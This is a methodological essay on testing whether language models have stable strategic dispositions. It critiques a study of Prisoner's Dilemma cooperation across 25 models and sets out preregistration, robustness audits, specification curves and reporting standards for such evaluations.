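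This estimate probably overcorrects. Ten of the 13 fixed strategies react to the model's moves, so Opus, which cooperated in every first round, prompted some of the cooperation it received. The estimate also assumes that each model would respond the same way to other opponents. But the direction of the bias is clear, and the paper's comparison of averages doesn't correct for it.

The data Affonso describes should allow a matched comparison, because both groups played fixed strategies. The supplement charts all 25 models against each of the 13 strategies in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, but with one trial per condition, each frontier model's row rests on just 13 games. The frontier models also did not all play the same set of conditions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has 56 cooperation games and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 90.

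The trial counts raise a similar doubt about the other 16 models. In a complete design the counts would be equal, but they run from 4,532 down to 1,529, in steps that average 200. One pairing of two models would produce 190 trials (38 games, each played five times). Most likely, the list counts each pairing for only one of its two models. The design could then be complete, but if the cooperation rates use the same records, one model's average includes games against all fifteen others, while another's includes only games against its own copy and the fixed strategies.

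*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids unmatched opponents by evaluating each player's response to every possible history of its opponents' play. Every player then faces the same situations, whatever it did earlier.

Large gaps remain within each experiment after adjusting for how cooperative the opponents were. Among the smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 55 percentage points more often than GPT-5 Nano, or an estimated 40 points more after adjustment. Among the frontier models, Opus led GPT-5.3 by 48 points, or an estimated 31 after adjustment. Nano hardly ever cooperated, whether its opponent had cooperated or defected. If those two rates hold, no mix of opponents could raise its overall cooperation rate above about 2 per cent.

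### What the conditional rates can show

Affonso sorts the models into types by how they respond to the opponent's last move. "Strict reciprocators", such as Opus, usually cooperate after the opponent cooperates and rarely do so after it defects. "Grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Flash, almost never cooperate after the opponent defects, a pattern Affonso compares to grim trigger.

These two probabilities cannot identify a grudge, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection. It differs from grim trigger only when an opponent cooperates after an earlier defection, and the published table doesn't list those rounds separately. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, so it should also count as a grudge-holder under the supplement's rule, but the paper calls it a strict reciprocator.

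Reactive opponents can also make a model look reciprocal when it isn't. For example, a model might ignore its opponent, cooperating throughout half its ten-round games and defecting throughout the other half. A tit-for-tat opponent would copy the model's previous move each round. Across all the games, the model would cooperate after 90 per cent of the opponent's cooperations and after none of its defections, which is close to the profile of Opus. An opponent that does the opposite of the model's last move would produce the reverse pattern. Such opponents may have contributed to the odd result for Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after a cooperation (14.3 per cent).

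Opus differs from the imaginary model. According to the supplement, the frontier Claude models cooperated 100 per cent of the time with the always-cooperator and far less with the always-defector. Neither opponent reacts to the model's moves, so the difference is good evidence of real reciprocity.

Claude appeared much more forgiving in an earlier study. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which older models made almost 32,000 decisions. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports that Claude returned to cooperation about 63 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, and Gemini about 3 per cent. Affonso's Claude models cooperated after only 4 to 9 per cent of defections. The two results may be compatible, because Affonso's figure also includes rounds in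 which both players had defected, and the model versions differ.

### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of its games in round nine but in none of its 61 games in round ten, when its opponent could no longer punish a defection. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent, while Opus's stayed level, at 56 and 57 per cent.

The objections about opponents mostly don't apply to these patterns. A change between rounds nine and ten is measured within one model's games, against the same opponents, so it doesn't matter that another model had easier opponents. The samples are also larger than the methods section implies. It gives 7 to 20 games per model, but the percentages and the other tables are consistent with 72 games for Opus.

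The explanation is less secure. Affonso suggests that the frontier Claude models may treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake. But a model that copied its opponent's last move without accounting for the end of the game would also keep cooperating in round ten, and Opus plays close to that rule. Affonso acknowledges that the models may simply not apply backward induction. The description also doesn't fit all four models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61 to 32 per cent.

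A single-round game would help separate the explanations, because there is no earlier move to copy. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Kundu and colleagues saw the same in Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus also defects in a single-round game, its cooperation in round ten is a response to its partner, not a value it holds regardless of what its partner does.

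### Companies, generations and other games

Affonso calls the company behind a model the "dominant predictor" of cooperation, but reports no test that compares it with other predictors. In a rough comparison based on the published averages, the company accounts for 40 per cent of the variance between the 25 models, but a random division into seven groups would account for about 25 per cent. The division into two experiments accounts for 36 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent by chance. That division largely follows model size, so the effects of size and opponents are mixed together, and either could matter more than the company.

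Anthropic's lead also depends on the experiment. Its four frontier models cooperated more than the other five, but among the 16 smaller models Haiku came fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The vocabulary in the models' reasoning showed almost no overall separation between companies, scoring 0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Anthropic's models did form a cluster, but each OpenAI model resembled another company's models more than it resembled OpenAI's other models.

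The paper also reports that OpenAI's models became less cooperative with each generation while Google's became more cooperative. Its OpenAI series puts GPT-4.1 Nano after GPT-4.1 Mini, although the two differ in size, not generation. Each row of the table below covers only one size class and one experiment.

| Models | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
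| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Cooperation did fall across OpenAI's small models and rise across Google's Flash models. In both cases, the models' response to a cooperating opponent changed in the same direction as their overall cooperation, so the mix of opponents doesn't fully explain the trend. But cooperation in OpenAI's full-size models fell and then mostly recovered, and Google's newer Pro model cooperated less than the one before it. A company's next model could therefore cooperate more or less than its last.

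The paper is wrong to warn that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. GPT-5 Mini defected in 94 per cent of rounds and GPT-4o Mini in 50 per cent, so GPT-5 Mini defected less than twice as often. The figure of 33 comes from comparing how often GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 *Nano* cooperate. The practical point still stands, because GPT-5 Mini almost never cooperates.

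A personality should also carry over to other games, but the evidence that it does is thin. Affonso found that models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining. GPT-5 Nano was lowest on both cooperation and trust, but Llama 3.3 cooperated only 20 per cent of the time and still scored 0.59 on the trust index, slightly above the Anthropic average of 0.57.

The supposed agreement on competitive play also needs re-examining. Affonso says that the models approximated the equilibrium in matching pennies. But when the order of the options is shuffled, a model that always picks the first option would also appear to do so, as Foster's models did.

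### Predicting conditions that nobody has tested

If a model has a disposition, a tester who knows it should be able to predict what the model will do under a new condition.

Affonso's figures for Opus allow such a prediction. The frontier models never played their own copies, so self-play is a new condition for them. If Opus opens with cooperation, then cooperates with probability 0.928 after a cooperation and 0.045 after a defection, two copies would cooperate in about 76 per cent of decisions over ten rounds. But Opus reportedly always cooperated with the always-cooperator, which suggests a different rule, that it never defects first. Under that rule, two copies would always cooperate. Both rules draw on the same published results, and a few dozen self-play games could show which is closer to Opus's behaviour.

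*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, attempted prediction on a larger scale. It analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, and its method needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios per forecast. The measure of success was

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the observed behaviour in held-out case *i*, $\hat y_i$ is the forecast and $\bar y$ is the average of the observed values. A perfect forecast scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a forecast that does worse than that gets a negative score.

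The workshop abstract reported an $R^2$ of up to 0.70. In a later version, Za, Panos and Čuhel added that the average was 0.51. The average is a better guide to what a tester can expect, because 0.70 is the best of several results. If the rates being predicted had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the typical error would be about 16 points with an $R^2$ of 0.70 and about 21 points with an $R^2$ of 0.51. Errors of that size are small enough to tell a very cooperative model from a very uncooperative one, but too large to rank two similar models.

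Even so, an average of 0.51 from so few scenarios is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no stable tendencies. It is unclear how much of that figure reflects differences between models, because if every model cooperates more in some scenarios than in others, a forecast can succeed by learning about the scenarios alone. A fair test would compare the forecast with one that uses only the average of the other models. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families, so an average over models would sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong.

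The held-out scenarios must also be absent from the calibration data. If a tester runs each scenario 20 times and splits the runs at random between the calibration and test data, a forecast can score well by repeating each scenario's calibration result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split. In a stricter version, it holds out a whole type of test and removes any calibration question whose payoffs match those of a held-out question.

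*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicted models' responses in progressively less familiar held-out conditions: kinds of instruction absent from the training data, then unfamiliar subject areas, then both at once. Predicting the responses of more capable models required less information about the particular setting, so their behaviour may be more coherent than that of weaker models.

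Even when a predictor forecasts an agent's decisions well, the disposition may not belong to the model alone. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a predictor on bargaining and negotiation games between 13 frontier models given the same prompts. They then tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its Lite version but with different prompts and control programs. Given up to 16 of an agent's earlier games, the predictor forecast its next decision better than a large language model that received the same games in its prompt. The predictor learned a tendency of each agent's model, prompt and program together, so a good forecast for one agent would not show that Gemini in general has the same tendency.

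Affonso's data could support a test of this kind without new games, because the 16 smaller models played both fixed strategies and one another. A researcher could estimate each model's rule from its games against fixed strategies alone, then forecast all 120 pairings between different models. If those forecasts are clearly more accurate than forecasts that give every model the same average rule, the differences between the models carry over to new opponents. Testing whether they also carry over to new prompts would require new games.

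## What to report before claiming a disposition

Affonso's paper gives enough detail for a reader to discover that the models faced unequal opponents, but only after the games had been played. A tester can avoid most problems of this kind by deciding before the first run what the claim is, which changes to the test the claim should hold under, and what result would count against it.

### Writing the claim first

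"The model is cooperative" is hard to test because it is unclear which result would refute it. A tester who means that the model responds to its opponent's last move could instead write: "In ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against an opponent that moves at random, the model cooperates at least 30 percentage points more often after the opponent cooperates than after it defects." This version specifies the game, the opponent and the smallest difference that would support the claim. The tester should add the model version and settings, and state whether the claim covers only the tested prompts or a wider family of prompts.

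Preregistration means writing down the plan before collecting any data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, describes a stricter version in which evaluators also draft the results report, and get it approved, before they start work on the model. In a game study, the draft could contain the final tables with blanks for the numbers. Including a blank for the lowest rate across prompts will make that rate harder to omit later.

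### Changes that should not matter and changes that may

Ye and colleagues provide TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a checklist of possible changes. It includes changes of representation, which present the same simulation to the model differently, and changes of design, which alter the simulation itself. The examples below apply the checklist to repeated games.

| Part of TRAILS | Dimensions | Examples in a repeated game |
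|---|---|---|
| Representation | format, order and placement of instructions, wording, presentation of the history, sequence of interactions | a persona in sentences or a table; the goal before or after the payoffs |
| Design: the agent | model and settings, persona and goals, reasoning, memory | another temperature; a selfish goal; a record of only the last three rounds |
| Design: the interaction | rules of interaction, interventions | chat between rounds; a warning after each defection |
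| Design: the whole system | structure of the environment, size and make-up of the population | who can play whom; a mix of several models |

The tester then judges, for each claim, whether a change is "context-relevant", meaning that it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. This judgement doesn't follow from whether TRAILS classes the change as one of representation or design. Ye and colleagues treat a change in a game's framing as relevant, although it is a change of representation. In a simulated social network, they treat a change in the number of past rounds that agents remember as irrelevant to their claim, although it is a change of design.

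This definition was written for simulations of people. For a claim about a model's own disposition, a better test is whether the change gives the model a reason to act differently. Telling the model that its opponent sometimes makes mistakes gives it such a reason, but reordering the options usually doesn't.

The checklist has overlaps and gaps. Cutting the history to the last three turns is listed under representation, even though it removes information, while a similar limit on memory is listed under design. The opponent's rule has no dimension. TRAILS also deliberately leaves out measurement, which would include how a program counts unreadable replies. Anyone using games to test a model therefore has to add opponents and scoring rules to the list.

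### The audit card and its verdicts

The Social Simulation Audit Card, from the same paper, turns the checklist into five steps. The researcher states the claim, classifies each change, registers the planned variations and the criterion for keeping the claim, reports the size and uncertainty of each effect, and then chooses a verdict. The examples in the table use the invented claim about a 30-point gap.

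| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | the claim meets its criterion under every change tested, with adequate coverage and precision | the gap exceeds 30 points under every wording and story |
| Scope-limited | the claim holds in only some of the relevant conditions | the gap exceeds 30 points with friends but not with rivals |
| Implementation-sensitive | a change that should not matter substantially alters the conclusion | the gap falls to 10 points when the history is in sentences |
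| Inconclusive | the tests cover too little or are too imprecise | the interval for the gap runs from 10 to 50 points |

Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably. They classified the persona's format as irrelevant, but changing it shifted cooperation by 75 points, which made the claim implementation-sensitive. They also concluded that any claim about cooperation should name the framing. Changing the layout of the history, which they also classified as irrelevant, shifted cooperation by 6 points. They could not judge whether that mattered because they had set no tolerance. The shift would have counted against the claim under a tolerance of 5 points, but probably not under one of 10.

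Their second example is a stronger argument for setting the criterion first. 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a simulated social network, and the claim was that echo chambers formed. Ye and colleagues had already audited this claim in their May 2026 position paper, which introduced TRAILS. Interactions between agents with the same stance made up 46 per cent of the total in the network that started with the least clustering, and 54 per cent in the other two. The May paper used 50 per cent as the dividing line and called the claim scope-limited. In October the verdict was inconclusive, because the researchers had not shown whether the results crossed a specified criterion.

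Some of the results for GPT-5.2 changed too. Showing agents more posts strengthened the echo chambers in the May paper but had no clear effect in the October one. Making agents active more often had no clear effect in May but a significant one in October. The October paper explains how it relates to the May paper but does not mention these changes. Both papers describe the same five steps and four verdicts, so they disagree about the example rather than the procedure.

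### Showing every result at once

Suppose the tester of the 30-point claim varies three features that should not matter: the position of the cooperative option, the layout of the history and the letters used as labels. Crossing them gives eight prompts. The tester plays 100 games with each, and the 95 per cent interval for every gap extends about 7 points either way. The invented results are in order of the gap:

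| Gap | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperative option | History | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 58% | 40% | second | sentences | K, W |
| 22 points | 61% | 39% | second | sentences | Q, X |
| 51 points | 82% | 31% | first | sentences | Q, X |
| 54 points | 79% | 25% | second | table | K, W |
| 57 points | 84% | 27% | first | sentences | K, W |
| 59 points | 83% | 24% | second | table | Q, X |
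| 66 points | 88% | 22% | first | table | Q, X |
| 69 points | 90% | 21% | first | table | K, W |

The average gap is about 50 points, which is above 30. But both small gaps come from prompts that give the history in sentences and list the cooperative option second. A tester who started from the prompt in the bottom row and changed one feature at a time would have missed this. Changing only the history format to sentences lowers the gap from 69 to 57 points, and changing only the option order lowers it to 54. If these effects were additive, making both changes would leave a gap of 42 points, but the actual gap is 18.

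This layout is a simple version of a specification curve, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed in *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020). Researchers list the reasonable ways to analyse a dataset, plot the results from smallest to largest, and mark below each one the choices that produced it. They then test whether the results as a whole could have arisen without a real effect. Multiverse analysis, from *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* by Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), similarly repeats an analysis on every reasonable version of the processed data.

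Both methods start from existing data, so trying another option takes very little extra work, whereas a new prompt requires new games. But game studies also involve choices of analysis, such as whether to exclude unreadable replies or count them as defections, and whether to include the last round. Those two choices turn the eight sets of games into 32 results without running more games.

The joint test is also easy against a random opponent, whose moves don't depend on the model's. If the model ignored its opponent, its moves in one game would fit the opponent's moves from any other game equally well. A program can shuffle the opponent's moves among the games with the same prompt, recalculate all eight gaps and take their median. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large a median gap chance alone would produce.

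The 30-point claim fails under two of the eight prompts, so it is implementation-sensitive. The weaker claim that the model cooperates more often after a cooperation than after a defection holds under all eight, since even the smallest gap is clearly above zero. A tester who picked the criterion after seeing the table could therefore report either verdict.

The tester also cannot keep the 30-point claim by restricting it to histories shown in a table, because the layout was on the list of changes that should not matter. A company that always uses tables could reasonably make the narrower claim, but it would need to test it on new games, because the restriction was based on results from the old ones.

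### What official guidance covers

Most official guidance covers what models can do rather than what they tend to do. The Network's guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test of cooperativeness is a propensity evaluation, so the guide applies to it only by analogy.

The guide's advice on settings and repeats applies well here. Evaluators should justify their temperature and top-p, report the reasoning effort, run several trials of each item and give a measure of uncertainty. The guide sets no minimum number of trials, since the number depends on the evaluator's budget and a calculation of statistical power.

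The advice on prompts for capability tests applies less well to dispositions. In a capability test, evaluators may rewrite a prompt until the model performs well, because failure under a poor prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A disposition has no best prompt in this sense, and a tester who kept the wording that produced the most cooperation would be choosing the result. Pilot games are still useful for finding prompts that the model misreads. The Network recommends separate items for exploration, tuning and the final test, and suggests 70 to 80 per cent for tuning as a starting point. A test of cooperativeness needs little tuning, so the tester can save most of the prompts for the final runs.

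In the United States, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The Network's guide still cited the draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the draft's recommendations, including that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items beside the averages and bear in mind that their analysis may not account for variation in prompt format.

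The Princeton researchers think the draft is too lenient on repeats, which it treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want to make several runs of every task a basic requirement. When they tested 14 models five times on each task, the same agent often got different outcomes under identical conditions. Agents often coped with technical faults but failed when somebody reworded an instruction. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. These tests measured success at tasks, not cooperation, but they are a reason not to assume that a more capable model has more stable dispositions.

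In a second NIST report, Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their statistical assumptions and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but the averages alone don't show how the results differed. On the set about reading tables, the models answered any one question more consistently, while their scores varied more from question to question.

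### The minimum record

Evaluation Cards, a community site that collects evaluation results, encourages developers to disclose their sampling settings, reasoning budget, output length, test software and number of attempts. A study of games must also describe the opponents and histories. The table lists a reasonable minimum.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
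| Prompts | full text of each, including the system prompt and the format of the history, and how the tester chose them |
| Opponents | each one's rule, its description in the prompt and its weight in any average |
| Sampling | temperature, top-p, seeds and output limit, or a note that the provider fixes them |
| Reasoning | effort level and any token limit |
| Runs | number per condition, rounds per run and the unit of analysis |
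| Invalid answers | number in each condition and how the program counts them |
| Results | the rate in every condition, before any averaging |
| Spread across prompts | lowest and highest rates, and the standard deviation after subtracting sampling noise |
| Intervals | a 95 per cent interval for each main result, and whether it covers the tested prompts or a wider family |
| Plan | the claim, criterion and margin set in advance, and every later change |

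The provider matters even for an open model with a fixed version name. According to the Network, some providers serve a model with less precise weights or a faulty prompt template, which can change its behaviour in ways that aren't obvious from the averages. The guide suggests comparing a few results with published scores. Few dispositions have published scores, so the tester could first run a small standard ability test on the same service.

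The tester should also keep the full logs, including the model's written reasoning if the service provides it. Other researchers can then apply a different scoring rule or count how often the model's output refers to the possibility of being in a test.

### One sentence at three levels of evidence

Suppose a draft paper about the invented model contains the sentence "The model is a reciprocator." Each replacement below should also include the version number and settings, which are omitted here for brevity.

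| Evidence | What the tester can write |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 100 games | "With one prompt, the model cooperated after 90 per cent of a random opponent's cooperations and 21 per cent of its defections." |
| All eight prompts, 800 games | "Under all eight prompts, the model cooperated more often after a random opponent's cooperations than after its defections, but the gap ranged from 18 to 69 points." |
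| The same games, plus 20 new prompts drawn at random from a defined family, each against opponents that cooperate 30 or 70 per cent of the time; the predicted gap appears in all 40 combinations | "Against opponents that move at random, the model tends to return cooperation across this family of prompts, though how strongly depends on the format." |

The evidence from new prompts and opponents supports a statement about a tendency, because the tester predicted those results before running the games. The statement still needs the word "tends", because even if 20 randomly drawn prompts produce no exception, the gap could be missing under as many as 14 per cent of the prompts in the family, at 95 per cent confidence. The statement also doesn't cover opponents that react to the model's moves, or any other game.

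### When to use a mean, a range or a worst case

A mean is the right summary when results add up over many uses. For example, a company whose model bargains thousands of times a day cares about its average earnings, which the mean estimates if the tester weights each condition by how often it occurs in practice. A claim that the model behaves consistently depends instead on the spread across conditions, with the mean as context.

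The worst case matters when a single failure does serious harm, or when someone else can choose the condition. A bargaining partner who can send messages to the model writes part of its prompt, and may try different wordings until one makes the model give in. An average over random wordings is a poor guide to what that partner can achieve. The Network similarly recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

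Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a model always betrays its partner under 1 per cent of the prompts in a family and never under the rest. A tester who draws 20 prompts at random has an 82 per cent chance of missing all of the bad ones, however many times each prompt is repeated. With 100 prompts the chance is 37 per cent, and with 300 it is 5 per cent. The model's average would look excellent, yet it would betray its partner in about 10,000 of every million games with prompts drawn evenly from the family.

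A search that concentrates on the prompts with the worst results so far, like the one Sclar and colleagues used for formats, can find failures faster. It doesn't show how common they are, so the tester also needs a random sample. Since no search covers every prompt, the tester should describe the search and call the result "the lowest rate found" rather than the worst case.

Princeton University researchers recommend reporting how severe failures are as well as how frequent. A cooperation rate counts betraying a partner who has cooperated for nine rounds the same as retaliating against one who has just defected, so a tester concerned about harm should count unprovoked defections separately.

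### Cost and flattering choices

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with two versions each make 1,024 prompts, before the tester adds any opponents. In the May position paper, Ye and colleagues reply that exploratory results need only modest checks, causal claims need more, and claims meant to guide policy need the most. They advise researchers to start with the changes most relevant to the claim, try several versions of each, and test several model families before generalising about language models.

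That is sensible, but the same paper points out that nobody can tell which changes matter without testing them. A tester could start with a pilot that varies all the features at random, with a few runs of each prompt, and then run a larger experiment on the features that seem to matter. A small pilot can miss interactions between features, so the larger experiment should also include some random combinations. The games can be cheap to run, as they were for Huynh and colleagues, though long reasoning by the most capable models would cost more. A tester who can afford only one prompt can still publish the result as a claim about that prompt.

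The tester's choice of variations is a harder problem. Eight nearly identical wordings will make almost any model look robust, while a hostile tester can search for one strange prompt that makes it look erratic. Classifying the changes can also introduce bias. If a tester calls a damaging change relevant, the verdict can shift from "implementation-sensitive" to "scope-limited", which sounds less like a fault. These labels can be debatable, as with GPT-5.2's persona, where the emphasis changed slightly along with the format.

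Preregistration stops testers from changing the labels after seeing the results, but it doesn't stop them from planning an easy test. Generating the prompts at random from published rules gives testers less room to pick easy ones. They can also ask a critic of the claim to propose some of the variations, and agree with the critic before the runs on which variations should not affect the model's behaviour.
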